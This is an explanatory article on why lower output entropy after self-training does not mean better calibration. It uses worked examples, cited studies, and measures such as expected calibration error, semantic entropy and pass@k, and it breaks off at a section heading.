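# Lower output entropy and miscalibration in language models trained on their own outputs

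## What do entropy, confidence and calibration mean for a model trained on its own outputs?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Self-training is any further training of a model on text it generated. Developers use it to improve a model without paying people to write or grade answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) note in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that something similar also happens by accident when a model is trained on recent web text, because models wrote some of that text.

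After self-training, a model usually spreads its probability over fewer outputs and assigns more confidence to its answers. The added confidence may be justified if the model is also right more often, but otherwise users get the same mistakes with more confidence. Telling these cases apart requires distinguishing entropy, confidence and calibration, which people often confuse.

### One round of self-training

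Sumit and colleagues ran about as plain a loop as one can build, on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. One round goes like this:

1. Sample answers. The model answers 3,000 trivia questions, once each.
2. Select or score the answers. In their basic loop this step is empty, and every answer goes into the training set, right or wrong.
3. Update the model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the sampled answers become more probable.
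4. Test on new questions. They used 600 multiple-choice exam questions that did not overlap with the trivia.

The updated model then answers the same 3,000 questions and the round repeats, five times in all.

Many methods do put something in step 2. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version, which draws N answers to each question, scores them all and fine-tunes the model on the best one. The score can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The source of the score matters most for this subject.

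It can come from a verifier, which is an outside check of correctness, such as a comparison with a known answer or a unit test (a short program that runs the model's code and compares the result with the expected one). A verifier adds information about what is correct that the model may not have had.

The training signal can come from a copy of the model that sees extra information. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which two copies of one model start from the same weights. The student copy writes an answer from the question alone. The teacher copy, whose weights stay frozen, also has the reference solution in its prompt, and it assigns next-token probabilities at each point of the student's answer. Training then pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The reference solution therefore brings correct information into training, but the deployed model will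 not have that solution in its prompt.

The score can also come from the model's own agreement or confidence, without any outside signal. Huang and colleagues study this case and acknowledge that no such procedure can create information the model lacks, but they argue that the model may have information that is hard to extract. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response among all possible ones can take a great deal of computation. Training on the more probable responses helps if they also tend to be correct. For one small model, Phi3.5-Mini, correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems did have noticeably higher probability than incorrect ones. But the whole method depends on this condition, and the training loop itself has no way to check it.

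### Entropy and sharpening

Entropy is the average surprise of a probability distribution. An outcome with probability $p$ carries a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits: 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads, close to 0 for something almost certain. Weighting each outcome's surprise by its probability gives

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another answer 40% of the time. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or 0.97 bits, just below the 1-bit maximum for two outcomes. If training moves the split to 95/5, the entropy drops to 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322, or 0.29 bits. Entropy can be measured over next tokens, whole responses, or final answers (counting different wordings of the same answer as one), and it can fall at one of these levels without falling much at another. Sumit and colleagues measured entropy per token on the answers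 the model generated for its own training, and found that it fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.42 to 0.17 bits (converted from nats, at about 1.44 bits per nat).

The move from 60/40 to 95/5 is a case of sharpening, which here means any change that moves probability onto outputs the model already favoured. Huang and colleagues define the term through the score: sharpening tilts a model towards responses that get a higher score from the model itself. When that score is the logarithm of the response's own probability, the two definitions meet, and the mathematics is short. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of response $y$ to question $x$, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The best solution to their reinforcement-learning problem is then proportional to

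$$\pi(y \mid x)\cdot e^{\log \pi(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

If training fully succeeds, it raises every probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. A 60/40 split becomes roughly 69/31 when $\beta = 1$ and 95/5 when $\beta$ is near 0.16. In both cases, the favoured response gains the same amount of probability whether it is right or wrong.

### Confidence and the four ways of reading it

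Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. Researchers can't read this probability directly from a language model, so they use proxies, four of which are common.

- Answer probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, one reads the probability the model puts on the letter of its chosen option, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did. For free text one can take the probability of the whole response. Long responses then look hopeless, because every token multiplies in another factor below 1, so *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) takes the $n$-th root for a response of $n$ tokens.
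- Agreement among samples. One asks the same question many times and counts the share of samples that match a given answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) suggests 20 samples as an example.
- A yes/no self-check. Kadavath and colleagues put the question and the model's own answer back into a prompt, offered the options "True" and "False", and read the probability on "True". The usual name for this number is P(True).
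- A stated number. The prompt simply asks for a confidence, often from 0 to 100.

These four measures of confidence can give very different results for the same model. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied each measure to the same set of answers from each model and counted the high-confidence errors, meaning wrong answers with higher confidence than the model's average for its correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share of errors that were high-confidence was 20.8% by token probabilities, 32.1% by agreement, 48.6% by the self-check and 77.8% by the stated number.

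In other models, stated numbers can be the most reliable reading. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, also on TriviaQA. Its stated numbers were closest to its actual accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for agreement and 0.164 for the self-check. The readings disagree in newer models too. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash. It got 90.9% right, but its self-check averaged only 0.776, so it was underconfident by that reading. Yet on four of its nine errors, three further samples all repeated the wrong answer, which the agreement reading counts as complete confidence. Nine errors are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a model can be underconfident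 on average by one reading and fully confident in some wrong answers by another.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are the better signal. It reports that the result can depend on how the two are measured, even for the same answers. A claim that self-training made a model "more confident" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies how confidence was measured.

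*Mind the Generation Process* (2025) goes further and rejects agreement as a measure of confidence. In its example, a model answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight samples out of ten. Agreement gives that answer a score of 0.8, but the score only measures how often the model produces it. This is a bigger problem for self-training than for measurement, because a loop that selects answers by agreement would use "3" as its training target. Other confidence measures can have the same flaw, since a model could also give "3" a token probability of 0.8 or state 0.8 as its confidence. Testing is needed to establish whether any of these numbers can be read as a probability of being right.

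### Calibration

The test is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated when, for every confidence level $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c .$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. We can check this with simple arithmetic, one group of answers at a time. Suppose a model answers ten questions that each have two possible answers. It splits its probability 95/5 on five of them and 60/40 on the other five. Its confidence is the larger share, so it is 0.95 on the first five and 0.6 on the rest.

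| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.775 (mean of all ten) | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | +0.075 |

The model is overconfident in the upper group and calibrated in the lower one. The number in the bottom right corner is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary score, averages the sizes of the gaps over the groups, ignoring their signs. Five answers are far too few for a real test, because a model that is right 95% of the time would still miss at least one of five about 23% of the time.

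The average entropy over the ten questions is 0.63 bits, calculated from only the first two columns. If all ten answers were wrong, the entropy would still be 0.63 bits, but the overconfidence gap would rise from 0.075 to 0.775. Entropy depends only on the model's outputs, while calibration also depends on whether the answers are correct. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same dependence with a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy is $a$, its ECE is $|a - q|$. At a confidence of 0.9, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30, and one that is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 0.05, even though their confidence is identical.

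Output entropy can also be a poor guide to calibration in real training runs. Sumit and colleagues started from a model whose mean confidence on a multiple-choice test was 0.963 and whose accuracy was 0.573, which left its confidence little room to rise. They therefore rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy before the first round, kept that rescaling fixed, and measured the gap between the two after the fifth. In the basic loop, accuracy hardly moved (0.573 to 0.567) and confidence ended 0.049 too high. When they added a term to the training objective that rewards entropy, output entropy still fell by about 46% over four rounds, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was zero. In another variant, which trained on each answer only once and sampled from the model's full distribution, entropy stayed flat and confidence ended 0.073 too low. That last result comes from a single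 run. They also measured entropy on trivia answers and confidence on exam questions, so some of the mismatch between entropy and calibration may come from the change of task.

One finding in the same paper seems to conflict with this. Sumit and colleagues could correct most of the drift without an answer key by rescaling the model each round until its entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. In all but one variant, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE they got by fitting the rescaling to the correct answers. But they had used correct answers to calibrate the starting model, and accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 in every variant they ran. The starting model's entropy is a sensible target while accuracy stays the same. If training had raised accuracy to 0.75, the same procedure would have returned confidence to a level suited to a less accurate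 model.

### Why people take one for the other

Low entropy and overconfidence are easy to confuse because they often occur together. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how an overconfident model generates text with too little entropy and becomes repetitive, while an underconfident one generates text with too much and becomes incoherent. Low entropy and overconfidence were the same fault in the models that Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. These models looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, a single adjustment that flattens all the probabilities and so raises entropy, largely fixed the problem on three different tests.

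Entropy is also easier to measure than calibration. Training code already computes the token probabilities, so a developer can plot entropy at every step without any correct answers. Measuring calibration requires fresh questions with reliable answers, which take work to produce even for trivia. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand the answers that automatic matching had marked wrong, they found that four of DeepSeek Flash's were correct. A correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence if the model gave it with high confidence.

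## Can the same fall in entropy be warranted in one model and overconfident in another?

Yes, two models can start out identical and lose the same amount of output entropy in training, yet one can end up calibrated and the other badly overconfident. An invented example shows this clearly because we can set the accuracies ourselves.

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the right one is equally likely to be listed first or second. The starting model puts 0.60 on one of the two answers to every question. Its top-answer accuracy, which is the share of questions on which its most probable answer is right, is 60%. Confidence and accuracy match, so the model is calibrated. Training could then change it in several ways:

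- Model A keeps every top answer and raises its probability to 0.95. It is still right 60% of the time.
- Model B also puts 0.95 on its top answers, but many of those answers have changed, and 95% of them are now right.
- Model C puts 0.95 on its top answer for two-ninths of the questions and is right on 95% of those. On the rest it splits its probability evenly and is right half the time.
- Model D has a different starting point. It puts 0.60 on its top answers although 80% of them are right, and training raises its confidence to 0.80 without changing any answer.

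| Model | Confidence in top answer | Top-answer accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Entropy (bits) | Single-sample accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 60% | 0 | 0.97 | 52% |
| A | 0.95 | 60% | +0.35 | 0.29 | 59% |
| B | 0.95 | 95% | 0 | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| C | 0.95 on 2/9, 0.50 on 7/9 (mean 0.60) | 60% | 0 | 0.84 | 59% |
| D before | 0.60 | 80% | −0.20 | 0.97 | 56% |
| D after | 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.72 | 68% |

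Models A and B start training with the same entropy and end with the same entropy, 0.68 bits lower. Model B makes exactly as many mistakes as its confidence implies, but Model A is wrong on 40% of questions when its confidence implies 5%, so it makes eight times as many mistakes as a user would expect.

Model C, the least intuitive case, shows that a fall in entropy can be warranted without any rise in accuracy. Its accuracy stays at 60%, since (2 × 0.95 + 7 × 0.50)/9 = 0.60, and it may not have changed any of its top answers. Its lower entropy is warranted because it gives high confidence to a group of answers that are more reliable, whereas the starting model gave every answer the same confidence. A user can act on the high-confidence answers and check the others.

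In Model D the fall in entropy is warranted, because the model was underconfident and training raised its confidence to match the accuracy it already had.

Something similar happened in real training when Sumit and colleagues ran three variants of their loop that each lost about 46% of their output entropy over four rounds. The variant with a reward for entropy, described above, ended with no average gap. Another variant sampled from the model's full distribution, including the least probable tokens that the basic loop leaves out, and its confidence ended 0.026 too high. The third trained on four sampled answers to each question, and its confidence ended 0.094 too high. Accuracy was between 0.560 and 0.572 in all three, so it explains little of the difference between their gaps. The two variants with a gap were each run only once. In other variants, the gap had a standard deviation of up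 to 0.021 across repeat runs, so the 0.026 could be chance, but 0.094 is probably too large for that.

### The change in the gap

The comparison of these models comes down to one line of arithmetic. Write $\bar c$ for mean confidence and $a$ for accuracy, so that the overconfidence gap is $g = \bar c - a$. Subtracting the gap before training from the gap after it gives

$$\Delta g = \Delta \bar c - \Delta a .$$

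The gap grows by the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy. For Model A that is 0.35 − 0 = 0.35, and for Model B it is 0.35 − 0.35 = 0. Model C changes neither average. For Model D it is 0.20 − 0 = 0.20, which cancels the starting gap of −0.20. Entropy doesn't appear in the formula. It often moves with $\bar c$ but carries no information about $\Delta a$.

Model D also shows that the same change in confidence can repair one model and spoil another, depending on the starting gap. Sumit and colleagues saw the same effect with a fall in confidence when they replaced half of the self-generated training answers with reference answers, a standard defence against models degrading on their own text. The original model was far too confident, and its ECE fell by 0.072 over the five rounds. But when they applied the rescaling that had calibrated the original model to the trained one, the trained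 model was underconfident by 0.190. The training had lowered confidence a great deal, which helps a model that is far too confident but harms one that is already calibrated.

The rule has to hold at each level of confidence as well as on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model might put 0.95 on half of its answers and get 80% of those right, and put 0.60 on the other half and get 75% right. Its mean confidence and its accuracy would both be 0.775, so its average gap would be zero. But the 0.95 answers would contain four times as many mistakes as their confidence implies, and a user who discarded the 0.60 answers would lose many correct ones.

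Positive and negative gaps also cancelled out in the real loop. The variant with the entropy reward had an average gap of zero, but its ECE, which ignores signs, was 0.080. Most of that error was there from the start, since the rescaled original model had an ECE of 0.074. In the basic loop, overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy among the most confident fifth of the answers, which a user is least likely to check, dropped from 0.867 to 0.800.

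Sumit and colleagues also found a partial counterpart to Model C by training with a focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with confidence. Accuracy stayed flat (0.565), but confidence became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.711 to 0.742. The same chance rises from 0.50 to 0.66 between the starting model and Model C. Unlike Model C, which is calibrated, the real model was underconfident by 0.132 after training and needed rescaling. The experiment can't rule out that training less would produce a similar gain.

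### Why a gain in single-sample accuracy can mislead

Model A illustrates how easy it is to misapply the accounting rule to published results. Many papers on self-training report single-sample accuracy, often called pass@1, which is the chance that one answer drawn at random from the model is right. This accuracy can rise through sharpening alone.

The starting model's top answer is right on 60% of questions, and a random draw picks that answer 60% of the time. On the other 40% of questions the top answer is wrong, and a random draw avoids it 40% of the time. Single-sample accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. For Model A the same sum is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Accuracy has gone up by seven points although no top answer has changed. If the model puts $p$ on every top answer and a share $a$ of them are right, single-sample accuracy is

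$$s = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,p .$$

Single-sample accuracy rises with $p$ whenever more than half of the top answers are right, and it approaches $a$ as $p$ approaches 1. In that case, sharpening raises the accuracy of random draws toward that of the top answers, which stays the same. If only 40% of the top answers were right, the same sharpening would lower single-sample accuracy from 48% to 41%.

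The seven-point rise in Model A's single-sample accuracy does not justify any of the 0.35 increase in its top-answer confidence, because the two numbers describe different sets of answers. Confidence in the top answer has to be compared with top-answer accuracy. Measuring both confidence and accuracy on random draws also reveals the problem. The mean probability of a drawn answer is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.52 for the starting model and 0.905 for Model A, and the gap between this mean and single-sample accuracy grows from zero to 0.315. Reporting both accuracies is not enough to detect overconfidence, since Models A and C have the same top-answer accuracy and the same single-sample accuracy, but Model C is calibrated and Model A is overconfident by 0.35.

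*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the general case, with any number of possible responses. It sharpens the model by raising its response probabilities to a power $\alpha$, as in the formula given earlier, and asks how the chance of a correct response, $P(\alpha)$, changes. The answer depends on a quantity $\delta(\alpha)$, which compares the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses. If $\delta$ is the mean log-probability that the original model gives to correct responses minus the same mean for incorrect ones, with both means taken under the sharpened distribution, then differentiating gives

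$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha).$$

Sharpening therefore helps on a question when the correct responses are, on average, more probable than the incorrect ones, and does harm when they are less probable.

The effect is easy to find in real models. Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 responses to each question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This was more accurate than random sampling for every combination of model and task they tested, with no training and no outside information. It did not always beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of responses grew, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to predict correctness well or because the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

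*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of how much sharpening alone can raise a model's score. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.58% with standard sampling. With the same weights, it scored 13.75% when sampled from a sharpened distribution and 13.33% with greedy decoding. A training method that only sharpened this model could therefore report a gain of about four points, though that is little more than one problem out of 30.

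Researchers disagree about how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from sharpening. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) found that sampling from a sharpened base model, without further training, matched and sometimes beat a model trained with reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, however, the trained models stayed roughly 5 to 14 points ahead of sharpened sampling. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also found that training on task rewards consistently did better than sharpening. In its models with about four billion parameters, sharpening at sampling time did worse than ordinary sampling. The share probably varies with the model and the task, so further measurement is needed to tell whether a single-sample gain reflects new knowledge or sharpening.

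The obvious further measurement is majority accuracy, the accuracy of the most common answer among many samples, which estimates top-answer accuracy. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once rewarding correct answers and once rewarding the most common answer among 16 samples. Rewarding the most common answer mainly sharpened single-sample answers, and the run that rewarded correct answers ended with higher majority accuracy on new problems.

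But majority rewards and other label-free methods do not necessarily produce a pure Model A. In the runs by Wilson and colleagues, majority answers to new problems changed from wrong to right about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with majority rewards in which the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Its single-sample accuracy after training was higher than its majority accuracy before training, which would be hard to explain if the model had only moved towards its old majority answers.

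*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports a mixture of the two effects. The method trains a model to match a frozen copy of itself that has seen a solution reaching the majority answer. Single-sample accuracy on 83 competition problems rose from 66.0% to 76.5%. The gains were largest where the majority answer was right but had weak support, close to zero where the samples already agreed, and negative where the majority was confidently wrong. Sharpening would produce roughly this pattern. But majority accuracy also rose on the benchmarks that still had room for it, and the trained model solved some problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts before training. Sharpening would have made such rare answers rarer, so some of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. Even then, the accounting rule requires majority accuracy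 to rise as much as confidence, and the ten-point gain in single-sample accuracy doesn't show whether it did.

### The sharpness principle

Weather forecasts can also be confident but wrong, or reliable but useless. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters seek the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated. Sharpness means how concentrated a forecast is, so low entropy is one form of it.

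They showed why calibration is not enough with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. One forecaster used $\mu$ in its forecast, while another knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes and issued the same broad forecast every time. Both were well calibrated, since their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time. But the informed forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the other's. By the principle, the narrower intervals are better. The starting model in the example above resembles the uninformed forecaster because it gives the same confidence to every answer, so Models B and C are better than the starting model by the same principle.

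Gneiting and colleagues stated this principle as a conjecture for continuous quantities such as wind speed. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) credits Tsyplakov with a 2011 proof, which requires calibration at each forecast value, not just overall. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) applies the principle to classification, which is closer to choosing between answers.

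The proof also explains when entropy is informative. Pohle uses the term resolution for the amount by which forecasts reduce uncertainty about the outcome. For calibrated forecasts, measured in bits, it is

$$\text{resolution} = \text{uncertainty without a forecast} - \text{average entropy of the forecasts}.$$

With two equally likely answers, the uncertainty without a forecast is 1 bit. Subtracting a calibrated model's entropy from this gives the information it supplies about the right answer, which is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits for the starting model, 0.16 for Model C and 0.71 for Model B. Model A is not calibrated, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Its entropy would give 0.71 bits, but its top answers are still right 60% of the time and supply the same 0.03 bits as before training. For Model D before training, the formula gives too low a figure, 0.03 bits. Its top answers were right 80% of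 the time, so they already supplied 0.28.

The term "sharpness" has more than one meaning. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) uses it for how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions explain, which Pohle calls resolution. Model A is sharper than the starting model in the sense used by Gneiting and colleagues, but not in this one.

The principle therefore doesn't justify preferring Model A to the starting model, or treating a fall in entropy as progress before anyone has checked calibration. A confident forecast can be worse than one that ignores the available information. In Pohle's simulated problem, a forecaster who knows $\mu$ but predicts $-\mu$ has a mean squared error of 5, compared with 1 for a forecaster who uses $\mu$ correctly and 2 for one who ignores it and always predicts zero.

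The principle also doesn't show that a calibrated model is always better than a slightly miscalibrated one. Pohle considers a forecaster who sees $\mu$ with random noise and treats the noisy value as exact. This forecaster is miscalibrated, with a mean squared error of 1 plus the variance of the noise, but the forecasts are still better than always predicting zero if that variance is below 1. Similarly, a model with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90 has a gap of 0.05, but most users would prefer it to the starting model, which is calibrated and wrong 40% of the time. Perfect calibration is rare, so most real comparisons involve this trade-off and need a score that penalises both miscalibration and lack of information.

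## Did the answers become less varied, or only the wording?

Either can happen, and the entropy of the whole text doesn't show which. A model can lose most of its entropy by always phrasing each answer the same way, without becoming more confident in the answers. It can also become almost certain of one answer while the entropy of its text goes up. The examples so far avoided this problem because each answer had only one wording.

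### Answer entropy and wording entropy

Let $Y$ be the text a model writes and $A$ the final answer in it. The text determines the answer, so the chain rule for entropy gives

$$H(Y) = H(A) + H(Y \mid A).$$

The first term is answer entropy, the entropy of the final answers after merging all texts that give the same answer. The second is wording entropy, the average entropy among texts with the same answer. If the model reasons before it answers, wording entropy includes the variation in its reasoning.

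Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and has eight equally likely wordings for each. The table compares this model with two that training might produce.

| Model | Answer split | Wordings per answer | Answer entropy (bits) | Wording entropy (bits) | Total (bits) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60/40 | 8 | 0.97 | 3 | 3.97 | 0.60 |
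| Fewer wordings | 60/40 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| More wordings, one dominant answer | 99/1 | 16 | 0.08 | 4 | 4.08 | 0.99 |

The model with fewer wordings has lost three-quarters of its entropy. It still gives its top answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right as often as before, so its confidence and calibration haven't changed. The model in the last row has slightly higher total entropy than at the start, but its confidence has risen by 0.39. Unless its accuracy rose by about as much, it is overconfident.

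When a model writes out its reasoning, most of the output entropy usually comes from the wording. A 1,000-token solution with an average of 0.2 bits per token has about 200 bits of entropy. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the answer can account for at most 10 of those bits. A plot of token entropy during training therefore mostly tracks changes in the reasoning and phrasing.

Training can affect variety of wording and variety of meaning differently. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions trained further on people's preferences. On programming tasks, the preference-tuned models varied their words and syntax less but scored higher on "effective semantic diversity", which counts variety of meaning only among outputs of adequate quality. Their good outputs repeated one another more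 than those of models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they produced enough additional good outputs to offset the repetition.

Repeated training on model-written text seems to make both the answers and the wording less varied. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which each generation of models was trained on text from earlier ones. Variety fell in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, especially on creative tasks.

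### How to measure answer entropy

Merging equivalent answers is easy when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but harder in free text. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a general method and called the result semantic entropy. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. They used a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another.
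3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

"Semantic Uncertainty" (Kuhn et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three texts is 1.36 bits. Merging the two answers that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The other 0.89 bits came from differences in wording.

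Semantic entropy predicts errors better than the entropy of the text does. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues compared the two in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), using 30 combinations of model and task and ten samples per question. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the wrong answer had the higher semantic entropy 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for text entropy adjusted for length.

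The merging step is a weak point. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its judgments by hand, 92.7% were correct for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service for which some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different answers, so the model looked uncertain. Such errors can distort a comparison of a model before and after training. If the trained model always gave the full date, its measured answer entropy would fall even though only the wording had changed.

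Small samples also tend to understate entropy. For example, an answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from a set of ten samples about 60% of the time. Drawing more samples takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a small model to predict the distribution of meanings from the question alone. This model did about as well as sampling at flagging likely errors.

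Measuring semantic entropy in long passages takes an extra step because two passages may agree on some facts and disagree on others. For a set of biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy over new answers to those questions.

Semantic entropy can't detect consistent mistakes, which is its most serious limitation for self-training. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one attempt to the next, and warn that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Self-training can turn arbitrary errors into consistent ones. If a model gives a wrong answer in 60% of samples before training and 99% afterwards, its answer entropy on that question drops from 0.97 to 0.08 bits, so the mistake is harder to detect even though it is more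 frequent.

### Calibration at the level of meaning

Once equivalent answers are merged, agreement among samples can measure confidence for free text too. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this confidence matches accuracy. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and drew 50 samples per question. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning.

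Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and answering in a phrase or a sentence made little difference. Models with further training were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

These further-trained models had been trained in many different ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a third version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. This comparison makes the effects of the training methods easier to separate, but it covers only one family of models.

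Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. In pretraining, the less probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next, the larger its penalty. If a model puts 70% probability on its top answers but only 60% of them are right, it could reduce this penalty by moving some probability away from them. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the penalty. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds and removes these simple errors. DPO and reinforcement learning optimise other objectives, which don't necessarily correct them.

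Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own outputs uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, but this explanation doesn't apply to it. The penalty moves the model's confidence in each answer towards that answer's frequency in the training text. When the model generated that text and nobody removed the mistakes, wrong answers can be frequent.

In mathematics, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples gave it. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning could spoil calibration, because a model can't adjust the probability of its final answer before it can predict what that answer will be. To test this, they fine-tuned five base models to predict their own distribution of answers from the question alone. The models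 were better calibrated in the settings where these predictions were accurate.

This matters for self-training on mathematics, because the starting model may be underconfident. Like Model D in the previous section, it could become better calibrated as its answers converged. But too much training can make a model overconfident. The further-trained models were still underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step, but were overconfident on harder problems. Calibration on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to calibration on difficult ones.

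### Losing rare right answers

Confidence in the top answer says little about answers the model gives only rarely, and training can remove right answers from among them. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

If a model gives the right answer to a question with 5% probability, its pass@64 on that question is 96%. If training reduces that probability to zero, pass@64 also falls to zero, although single-sample accuracy falls by only five percentage points. The model has lost coverage, meaning that no number of samples will produce a right answer.

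A model can lose coverage without becoming overconfident, and vice versa. If the missing 5% goes to a new wrong answer, the model's top answer, confidence and answer entropy all stay the same, but its coverage of that question is gone. Model A in the previous section is overconfident by 0.35, but it still puts 5% on the right answer whenever its top answer is wrong, so its pass@64 over all questions is 98.5%.

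A user who sees only one answer gains little from high coverage. Coverage matters more when a verifier can pick out the right answer from many attempts. It also matters for further training with a verifier, which can only reward right answers that appear among the samples.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ from those $n$ would include a correct one:

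$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

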